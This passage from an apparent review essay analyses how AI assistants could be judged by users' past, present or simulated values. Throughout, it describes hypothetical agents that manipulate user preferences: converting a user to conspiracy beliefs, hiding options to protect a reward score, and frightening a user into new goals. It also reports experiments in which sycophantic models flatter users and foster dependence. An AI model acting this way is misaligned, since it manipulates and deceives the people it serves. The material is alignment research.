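Most of the accuracy came from the general model. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than versions given only demographic facts, although they were better at distinguishing one person from another. These results used GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232. Stronger models have appeared since, and the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained in 2026 did better on a different task, rating conversations.

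Correlation across people may be the wrong measure for a judge that serves one person. Mara's judge has to rank evenings correctly for Mara, whether or not it can tell her from her neighbour. Park and colleagues calculated correlation across questions for each person, which is closer to this task, and obtained much higher figures. These figures can still make a model look better than it is, because a model that knows only what most people like will rank many outcomes correctly for almost anyone. Such a model is least helpful where a person differs from most people, which is also where an override matters most.

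The distortions that Peng and colleagues found make this worse, because the errors were not random.

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- They relied on stereotypes, staying closer to the answers of the versions that knew only demographic facts than to the real people's answers.
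- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They leaned in particular directions. The twins were more accepting than their human counterparts of hiring by algorithm, for example, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive.
- They were too rational and well informed, and showed near-perfect knowledge where people made mistakes.

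A simulated judge with these faults would be a poor guide to Mara's views on partisan news, since the twins' answers also correlated less with people's answers on political questions. The twins' favourable bias toward technology is a particular problem in judging AI systems. If Mara's twin rated online targeting as more acceptable than she does, it would approve of conduct by her assistant that she would find intrusive.

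Researchers could ask Peng's participants what they thought, but they cannot ask a counterfactual self. Earp and colleagues describe a similar problem with patients who recover. A patient may say afterwards that the doctors chose correctly, but the illness or the treatment may have changed her, so her answer does not reliably show what she would have said before. Similarly, a year with the assistant may have changed Mara, so her answers afterwards do not reliably show what she would have valued without it.

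### What a perfect predictor would leave

Suppose better models removed all these errors. The effect on the charge depends on which Mara the model predicts.

A perfect model of Mara as she is now would always match her judgment, so it would never override it. But it would also rate an evening of opera with partisan news 17, as she does, and the assistant could again raise its score by changing her. A perfect model of her earlier self would remove that incentive. It would rate the same evening 3, exactly as the earlier Mara would have, which is 14 points below the rating given by the Mara who has to spend the evening. Better prediction cannot close that gap, because the scheme works only by keeping to her earlier values when her current ones differ.

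Accuracy answers more of the objection for incapacitated patients, because S has no present judgment to override. If the model correctly predicts what she would have chosen, much of the complaint on her behalf disappears. The rest depends on what people mean by autonomy. Benzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed German doctors and found widely differing attitudes to predictors. They suggest that some doctors may understand autonomy as authenticity, which means a decision respects a patient if it fits her preferences. A good predictor helps with that. Others may understand autonomy as sovereignty, which requires the patient to weigh the options and decide for herself. A prediction can't do that for her, and, as they point out, neither can a relative.

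On the second view, even a model whose choices always match Mara's would fall short if, like the butler who guesses every wish, it chose how she spent her evenings without asking. She might not mind, since many people are happy to leave small decisions to someone who knows them well. If she had agreed in advance to let a predictor choose for her, following its output might itself respect her choice. The same question arises on a larger scale when an institution replaces public participation with simulation.

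A perfect predictor would also have to predict how Mara wants decisions to be made. The 2024 proposal for patients includes these preferences because some people care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. If Mara wants to choose how she spends her evenings, an accurate model of her would predict that, and following the prediction would mean asking her.

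## Does an earlier or simulated judge freeze a person's values?

A perfect model of the earlier Mara would give the same ratings in ten years as it gives today, and so would a simulated self that developers fit once to her old data. The assistant cannot gain by changing such a judge's views, but nothing Mara learns in those ten years can change them either. A modelled judge can therefore produce value lock-in. Writers on the long-term future first used the term for whole societies, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person.

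### Why the starting point matters

Carroll and colleagues call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Besides the reward functions $R_\theta$, it has a set $\Theta$ of states of mind the person could come to have and a transition rule:

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

This gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the agent's action. If no policy is best under every $R_\theta$, they call the case normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose whose ratings count.

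In the conspiracy example, Bob is either a sceptic or a believer. If the recommender shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes or remains a believer. If it does nothing, he becomes or remains a sceptic.

| Bob's values | Rating when the recommender does nothing | Rating when it shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers record Bob's values on the first day and use them to score the next ten steps. If he starts as a sceptic, the recommender scores 100 by leaving him alone at every step and −1,000 by showing him a conspiracy theory at every step. It therefore never shows him one, so scoring by his earlier values protects him as the method's designers intended. The protection also holds if he picks up the belief from a friend, because the recommender still does best by doing nothing, which lets him drift back to scepticism.

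The same rule preserves whatever values Bob had when the developers recorded them. Suppose he was already a believer on the first day, perhaps because of another recommender. The rule then gives 1,000 for showing him conspiracy theories at every step and −1,000 for leaving him alone, so the recommender keeps him a believer. If a chance event restores his scepticism on the fifth day, he would rate the next showing −100, but the score still uses the 100 he would give as a believer, so the recommender converts him again.

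This could happen in ordinary products. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers fit a reward model to a user's current preferences, then use it to train the chatbot in long simulated conversations. If the user currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may learn to encourage them, even if the user would eventually have questioned them.

An agent can also have a reason to keep people away from experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player who cares about the team's score and also has a favourite job. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so a player who at first likes only delivering plates would like plate and onion work equally after handling a single onion. A robot scored by the player's initial tastes would have reason to block the way to the onions, even when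 handling one would raise the team's score, because a player who came to like onions would go on to choose onion work, which the initial tastes give no value.

Mara's assistant is in a similar position. Her earlier ratings give opera only 2, so if she came to love opera and started booking it herself, the assistant's score would fall. It could protect its score by not mentioning the free tickets. With a fixed judge, the assistant can't gain by changing her ratings, but it can still gain by controlling what she does later.

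Choosing the better starting point takes more information than the ratings provide. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her into exercise. Tired Diana rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once she has exercised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Bob's ratings are the same, yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the sceptical Bob. If they are right in both cases, a scoring rule cannot rely only on the structure of the model. It also needs further facts, such as whether the beliefs behind the ratings are true. People may also disagree about Diana, since a trainer that overrides her wish to be left alone is being paternalistic.

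### Working for an ambition the person has dropped

The case of Derek, the reluctant poet, shows a different kind of failure. Carroll and colleagues adapt it from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Once his assistant has pushed him into the life he comes to hate, Derek rates every step −10. After 100 steps his ratings total −1,000, even though the assistant has followed the best policy available under its scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can easily construct cases where this gap is arbitrarily large.

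The agent stops Bob's values from changing. It changes Derek's values itself, but the standard for judging the outcome stays the same. An agent may even give a person a new goal in order to serve an old one. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant therefore frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standard this outcome rates 0, the best possible score, but Charlie, now anxious and still short of his new target, rates it −5.

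A defence of the assistant in Derek's case needs something more than the fact that he once had the ambition, such as a request that the assistant hold him to it. People do sometimes choose an achievement over happiness, and a young writer might ask his friends not to let him give up. Scoring by initial values resembles a theory Parfit discusses, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to the aims one will have later. But a person who lives by that theory can reconsider his aims and act on the new ones, while Derek's assistant goes on acting for the aims he had at the start even if he reconsiders them.

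### Eight ways of choosing whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, including the four whose formulas appeared in the first section.

| Scoring rule | Whose values it uses | What it is meant to prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Serving values the person has dropped | Rewards changing the person, so it converts Bob |
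| Final | The person's at the end | Judging by views the person has since refined | Ignores every earlier objection, so it converts Bob even when the agent plans only one step ahead |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Gaining by changing the person's ratings | Keeps a believing Bob a believer and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Do-nothing | Those the person would have held without the agent | Holding people to values they would have outgrown anyway | Gives no credit for growth that the agent made possible, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
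| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but only under policies that leave the development of their values unaltered | All influence on values | Rules out teaching and therapy, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off later | Still favours clickbait, and makes the agent worse at long tasks |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Serving mistaken or manipulated values | The designers must know which set is correct, and serving it can still drive the person away from it |
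| Unanimity | Every set the person could come to hold | Leaving any possible self worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

Every rule fails in some cases, either by encouraging influence that seems wrong or by permitting almost nothing. The do-nothing and unanimity rules deserve a closer look because each is meant to let a person's values change.

The do-nothing rule allows for growth that would have happened anyway. Mara had an even chance of coming to love opera through a friend, which gave opera a counterfactual rating of 5. If the friend's influence would also have lowered her rating of pop by a point, her counterfactual rating of pop is 5.5. If the assistant's lessons win over everyone, Mara now rates opera 8 and pop 5, but her counterfactual ratings stay the same, so the judge still ranks pop above opera. An assistant scored this way could teach her to love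 opera and then keep playing her pop.

That restriction defeats the purpose of some products. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change in ways they would not manage alone. Without her trainer, Diana stays on the couch, so her counterfactual self never approves of a nudge. The rule doesn't protect Derek either. Left alone, he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the assistant follows his counterfactual self and pushes the real Derek into a life he hates.

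The unanimity rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, takes a more cautious approach. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another. It never adds one self's ratings to another's, so the selves don't have to use the same scale.

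This approach works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The approach works less well when the selves disagree about whether the agent should act at all. Bob's sceptical self blocks the agent from encouraging belief in conspiracy theories, which is a good result, but the same rule lets Diana's tired self block it from encouraging exercise.

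Mara's numbers give the same result. Suppose that without the assistant she would spend her evenings on pop with neutral news, which her earlier self rates 13. Her earlier self rates every other evening lower and so vetoes all of them, including the opera she asked to learn about. This happens partly because $R_\theta$ only rates evenings, so it leaves out Mara's wish to become someone who would rate opera higher than the 2 she gave it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what people want their own values to become.

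Suppose the developers had recorded that wish, and the earlier Mara valued learning to love opera at 4 points for every evening of opera. She would then score opera with neutral news at 13 instead of 9, the same as inaction. The later Mara prefers it to inaction by 11 to 8, so both would accept it. The earlier Mara would score opera with partisan news at only 7, so it would still fail. In this example, requiring unanimity would allow the change Mara wanted and block the one she didn't want.

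A harder problem is that $\Theta$ includes every state of mind the agent could bring about. If an assistant is persuasive enough to turn Bob against doctors, then his possible selves include one who distrusts doctors and would veto a reminder about a check-up. The better an agent is at changing people, the more vetoes it faces and the fewer actions the rule allows. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real cases, because inaction always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is conservative and suggest that if no action passes, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

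Averaging the selves' ratings would avoid the vetoes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice should weigh together the values of their past, present and future selves. Weighting Mara's two sets of ratings equally gives pop 10.5 and opera 10, with either kind of news. The assistant would then have no reason to prefer neutral news to partisan news, because the Mara it helped to create has half the weight.

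### Why preventing change can be a harm

Lock-in matters partly because people can lose something if their values never change. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) treats lock-in as a real risk. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

The second half of that demand needs an argument, because allowing someone to change is different from owing them the change. A society could systematically keep people from any pursuit likely to change what they cared about, such as a new religion or a demanding art. Its members might be perfectly satisfied, since they would never come to value what they were missing. Most people would still call the society oppressive. It would exercise arbitrary power over its members and keep them from shaping their own lives. Measures of satisfaction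 don't capture this harm, so it belongs to the objection from autonomy.

A modelled judge could have a similar effect without forbidding anything. Explicit measures tend to narrow people's attention to what they measure. Once a school has grade averages, teachers and students find it easier to overlook curiosity, which the averages do not record. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this pattern value collapse. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it looks for the best fit with its record of her values, it will find something close to what she already likes. She may never try the hobby that would have shown her what the record was missing, and neither she nor the developers would notice the loss.

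John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people have often been certain of moral opinions that later generations rejected, so some of today's are probably wrong too. He thought people have to act on their best present view, but should also protect the conditions that would let them find out it is wrong. Mill used this argument to defend free speech, and later writers have extended it to a person's plans for their own life.

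Mill's argument supports keeping values open to revision, but it doesn't endorse every revision or give a reason to trust Mara's latest values just because they are the latest. Her new taste for partisan news could be a mistake just as easily as her old indifference to opera. The argument therefore counts against any judge that nobody can correct, including one fixed permanently at her later values.

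### How much people's judgments change

How much this matters depends on how far people's judgments move when nobody is trying to change them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this for one kind of moral judgment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis.

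Each session contained 60 pairs, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results come from the 404 people, out of 1,410 who took part, who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. When they saw the same pair again, they gave a different answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers were least stable for pairs that required more trade-offs.

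Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models. Of the 404 participants, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both.

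Models each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but that model did worse than the single-person models for every group.

The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones to see how their accuracy changed over time. In the unstable group, models trained on session one, three or four made significantly more errors as the number of questions since training increased. For models trained on session two, the increase in errors was just short of statistical significance. Errors increased less in the other groups.

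All of this happened within two weeks, without an AI system trying to persuade anyone. A judge fitted to a single session would be partly out of date almost at once for more than a third of these people. But people can change an answer without changing their values. If someone reverses a decision within one session, tiredness or a lapse of attention is at least as likely an explanation as moral growth. The stable participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important, which could mean that they had settled on a view or were getting bored. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to distinguish these explanations.

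The study followed laypeople for a few days as they answered hypothetical questions, so it provides little evidence about how values develop over years. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but did not measure them.

### Refreshing the judge

The obvious reply to the worry about lock-in is that developers can update the judge. If they refit it to Mara every week, it will never be more than a week out of date.

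Carroll and colleagues examine a version of this in which the agent replans at every step, scoring the whole plan by the person's values at that step. This partly helps Derek. The assistant still pushes him into poetry, but once he hates it, the updated judge scores it badly and the encouragement stops. It does not help Bob if he starts as a believer. Each time the developers ask for his values, he says he wants more conspiracy theories, so each refresh helps keep him a believer. If chance restores his scepticism, though, the updated judge will not favour changing him back. Refreshing therefore lets people keep a change they reach some other way, but does not help them reach it.

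Refreshing a counterfactual judge can even make it worse. Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic, and something outside the recommender makes him a believer. A judge computed on the first day uses the values he would have had if the recommender had done nothing since then, which are the sceptic's values. A judge computed again today uses the values he would have if the recommender did nothing from now on. In that case he would become a sceptic again at the next step, but he is still a believer at this step, so another conspiracy theory earns 100. The recommender shows it, and he is still a believer when the judge is computed again tomorrow. This repeats every day, so he never recovers.

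In this model, the developers could free Bob by switching the recommender off for one step before each refresh, because his belief fades as soon as the recommender stops reinforcing it. This would not help someone whose change is permanent, and Mara may keep her taste for partisan news long after the assistant is gone.

Retraining can also bring back an incentive to change users that designers thought they had removed. Some recommenders choose only the next item, based on its predicted effect on a long-term measure such as how long a user will keep watching. Each round of retraining updates these predictions with the previous version's results. Carroll and colleagues show that under mild assumptions this process converges on the policy of an agent that plans for the long term. If such an agent would change users, the retrained recommender will learn to do so too.

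How often the judge is refreshed also affects how far people fall behind their circumstances, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show with a mathematical model. A user's values $V$ move toward the assistant's model of them, $M$, with strength $\alpha$, because a persuasive assistant built around your past values tends to reinforce them. They also move toward the values that suit the user's circumstances, $E$, with strength $w$. Meanwhile the assistant updates its model at rate $\lambda$:

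$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

If circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

The standard settings in their simulations are $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$. With these settings, the user's values lag 40 steps behind circumstances, compared with 20 steps for someone with no assistant. Updating the model five times as fast cuts the lag to 24 steps. If the assistant never updates its model, as with a judge fixed at the earlier self, the same equations imply that the user's values move only a third as fast as circumstances, so the lag grows without limit.

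Users may not notice, because in this model they keep using the assistant as long as its picture of them matches their own, even if both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They simulated a sudden change in circumstances and found that people weakly influenced by the assistant recovered quickly, while those strongly influenced remained badly adapted and kept using it heavily.

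These results depend on treating a close fit with circumstances as good. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim and that resisting a social trend can be a moral necessity. If everyone around Mara is drifting toward partisan news, an assistant that slows her down may be helping her. The model supports frequent refreshing as a remedy for falling behind, but it cannot show when a person ought to keep up.

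What a refresh lets back in is the assistant's own influence. Mara now says that she likes partisan news, partly because the assistant has been serving it. If the developers treat her answer as fresh evidence about her, they count the assistant's past choices as though they were her independent opinion. The assistant then serves more, and the next answer is stronger still. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this kind of double counting for factual beliefs. In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI system all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person combines their own observations with what the AI reports, while the AI learns from the people. If the AI gives their reports weight $\lambda_1$ and they give its reports weight $\lambda_2$, the group is certain to settle on a false answer when

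$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Below that threshold, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 cross it, so both sides can go wrong even when each discounts the other's opinion almost tenfold. With one person, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. On this model, a judge that developers refresh from a single user is therefore much less prone to getting stuck on a false belief than one refreshed from a whole population. The comparison has limits, since people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger crowd. The model also assumes there is a true value to converge on, and Mara's taste in news has none.

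The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied people's messages to ChatGPT and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of some new versions, consistent with a feedback loop. In other cases diversity increased, perhaps because people had found more uses for the system. Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people consulting an authority that summarised their own opinions. After 200 rounds, a group that began in two camps had nearly the same view.

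Never updating the judge therefore risks locking in the person's earlier values, while updating it at every step can again give the assistant an incentive to influence the person. Updating it at intervals in between reduces both problems but removes neither. Separating the changes that the assistant caused from the rest would again require the counterfactual model.

### Governing how preferences develop

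Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should stop looking for the right snapshot of a person and instead set limits on how an AI system may affect the development of their preferences. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions:

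- The person's layers of preference do not come into too much conflict.
- The person, looking back at the end, does not regret the course of events too much.
- The person's preferences do not move too far from a baseline.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences do not increase.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, so their condition on factual errors can distinguish Bob from Diana despite the identical ratings. Carroll and colleagues' scoring rules could not do this. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the condition bars the recommender from showing them, however much he comes to enjoy them. A nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The condition helps less with Mara, because a partisan newspaper can change her by choosing which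 stories to print, even if they are all true.

The limit on influence is the part that bears most directly on lock-in. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and calls the distance between them at step $t$ $\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)$. A policy must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every }t.$$

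Suppose developers measure distance by adding up the changes in Mara's ratings from a baseline of doing nothing, under which her tastes would have stayed the same. Her new taste in music is then 7 points from the baseline (1 for pop and 6 for opera) and her new taste in news is 12 (4 for neutral and 8 for partisan). A cap of 10 at any one step would allow the opera and stop the news partway. That looks like the right result, but it depends on the sizes of the changes, and the same kind of cap would have favoured the news if the opera lessons had changed her ratings more than the news did.

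The total budget $B$ also causes a problem because it counts the distance again at every step. If Mara's love of opera lasts 100 evenings, it uses 700 points. A brief obsession that moved her twice as far but vanished after ten evenings would use only 140. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget therefore penalises lasting growth more than a passing craze, which is close to the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

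Much depends on the baseline, as it does for a counterfactual judge. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it could be a human tutor. If a human music teacher would have given Mara the same love of opera, that change does not count against the system, and only the drift in her news does. They present the scheme as a sketch, without experiments, and do not specify the baseline, the size of the limits or how to measure distance. They also warn that doing nothing is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course already includes serious harm, such as addiction. A tight limit measured from that baseline would restrain an assistant that could help a gambler stop as much as one that encouraged him to bet.

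## Why a person's later approval can mislead

Both charges assume that we should defer to Mara's later judgment, but the assistant helped produce the tastes behind it. When an agent can bring about both an outcome and a person's approval of it, the approval may be poor evidence that the outcome was good for that person.

### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) begins with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever her mood.

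The same pattern of reasoning gives doubtful results in other cases, even though it looks good here. Parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, which would give him some hearing. If they decline it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose friendships and character have been greatly shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they declined. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby now will love the child and not wish she had waited. Someone who likes challenging authority can predict that joining the army reserves would make him respectful, and that he would then value being respectful. Harman thinks the predicted gladness doesn't show, in any of these cases, that the person should make that choice.

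In Harman's view, later gladness can mislead even when it isn't defective. She sets aside cases where it is, such as a drug that makes people pleased with terrible choices. She considers the young mother's gladness entirely reasonable, even if the mother knows that her life would have gone better had she waited.

Harman instead rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse placed to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed future self is like an expert whose opinion you can adopt early. What it is reasonable for a person to prefer, however, depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become, so it can change even when she learns nothing. The mother's preference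 is reasonable because she loves a particular child, but the fourteen-year-old has no such child yet and so lacks that reason.

Later gladness is still evidence on this view, and usually good evidence. Working on the paper really is the better choice, which explains both why Harman should do it and why she will be glad. The evidence fails when the gladness has some other source. Harman gives a partial list:

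- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would rest on misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for someone or attachment to them.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last of these could apply to Mara even if nobody deceived her. After a year of reading partisan papers, she may find it hard to take her earlier preference for neutral ones seriously. But she may find it just as hard to imagine not caring about opera, so the list gives developers no simple way to keep one change and reject the other.

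Stronger approval doesn't always follow the better choice either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because love stirs more feeling than prudence does. Similarly, the changed Mara rates her favourite evening higher than the earlier Mara rated hers, but that doesn't show that the change was good for her.

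Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees that the argument about deafness is bad but rejects Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Deafness closes off some possibilities and opens others, and Howard sees too little reason to think the child's life would go better with the implant. This objection need not defeat Harman's case against Reflection for Desires, because that case also rests on the example of the fourteen-year-old.

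Howard's own example is harder to dispute. An old French clown recalled on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but that would not have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard thinks people who reason this way go wrong by considering only one future. Anyone deciding for another person should also ask what that person would think after a different decision. If his father had left his legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad, and horrified by the idea of having them broken.

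Mara's assistant is more like the clown's father than like someone choosing for herself, because it also acts on another person and can predict that she will be grateful. But Howard's comparison doesn't favor either option in Mara's case. Whether the assistant changes her or leaves her alone, she will prefer the evenings she ends up with and be glad of the life she has.

Harman denies that either choice is acceptable in such cases. The fourteen-year-old will be glad whether she has a baby now or waits, but Harman thinks having one now would still be unreasonable. Harman assumes here that something other than a person's preferences can make one life better for her than another. Some philosophers instead hold that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires. Harman notes that, on their view, the fact that an action will leave a person with satisfied desires can itself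 be a reason to do it.

The disagreement affects Mara's two changes differently. It is hard to say what could make opera better for her than pop except that she enjoys it more. But the news she reads can affect things that don't depend on how she rates it, such as whether she understands a new law correctly or still gets on with her brother. Developers who want to discount her approval of partisan news on Harman's grounds would need evidence of such effects.

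### Preferences that fit the available options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster took the fable as his model for adaptive preferences. People who cannot have something may stop wanting it without realising why. Elster used the idea against theories that measure a society by how far it satisfies people's wants, because a society could score well by getting people used to having little.

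Elster distinguished this from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Someone who talked herself out of wanting a job may want it again when a vacancy appears, but someone who learned that she dislikes it probably won't. Suppose Mara's assistant gradually stops showing her neutral news, and she decides that neutral papers are dull. The developers could put the papers back for a month. If her rating climbs from 3 towards its old 7, their absence probably helped to lower it. If it stays at 3, the result is harder to interpret, because a habit she formed while the papers were missing could persist after they return.

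Some philosophers object to treating preferences as suspect merely because they fit a person's options. A boy who is too short for professional basketball may come to love coaching, and nobody needs to correct him. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that what matters is whether the person would endorse them on reflection. In the same year, Elizabeth Barnes criticised the claim that deaf people who are glad to be deaf have adaptive preferences. As Harman describes the claim, these people take a worse option to be better because they cannot escape it. On that description, their preference is adaptive only if deafness is worse, so calling it adaptive cannot prove that deafness is worse.

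Harman's position avoids this difficulty. She doesn't think a deaf person's gladness shows that deafness is as good as hearing, but she doesn't think the gladness is misguided either. This distinction between weak evidence and a mistaken preference helps answer the charge of disrespect. A developer can doubt that Mara's enthusiasm proves the assistant did well by her without telling her she is wrong to be enthusiastic.

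### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and companies face the same problem when they nudge people, that is, steer their choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether this means people's judgment before or after the nudge.

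It often makes no difference whether we judge an outcome by what a person wanted beforehand or by what they approve of afterwards. A forgetful heart patient wants to take his medicine and is glad to get text messages reminding him. A smoker who wishes he could stop finally does so because of the gruesome pictures on the packet. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Sunstein thinks cases like the smoker's are common, and found that 70% of about 200 people in an informal online survey agreed that they had some problem with self-control.

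The test works less well when the nudge itself produces the approval. If an employer enrols a worker in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she may like it and not want to switch. But she might have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if the employer had enrolled her in that instead. She would then judge herself better off under either plan. Sunstein says the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. To choose among the remaining options, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

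The economist Robert Sugden objected that in cases like these the test does not protect against paternalism. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler accept a mild paternalism and intended the test to limit it. He also admits that it may not be comforting if designers can pass the test by changing the people who apply it, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

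Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to life-changing experiences. They conclude that the test gives no unique answer for some such decisions, because people might be happy with whichever option they choose. They suggest that direct measures of welfare may show which life is better, although there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

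Mara's opera lessons pass the test at both times, since she asked for them and is glad she had them. Her new taste in news passes only if the later judgment counts. Sunstein describes a case with the same pattern, in which a man liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Most people would trust his later judgment because phoning at the wheel causes crashes, not because it came later. If the warnings had given him a groundless fear of driving, he might have given up driving and been just as glad.

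### Approval of AI that works against people

Philosophers' examples show that approval can mislead, and experiments with chatbots provide evidence that it does, at least in the short term. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

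Three experiments then measured the effect on 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to support or to criticise them. The table compares people who received support with those who received criticism.

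| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People nevertheless liked the flattering replies more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers the first and third experiments. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They also trusted it 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. Participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair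 about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many did not realise they were being flattered.

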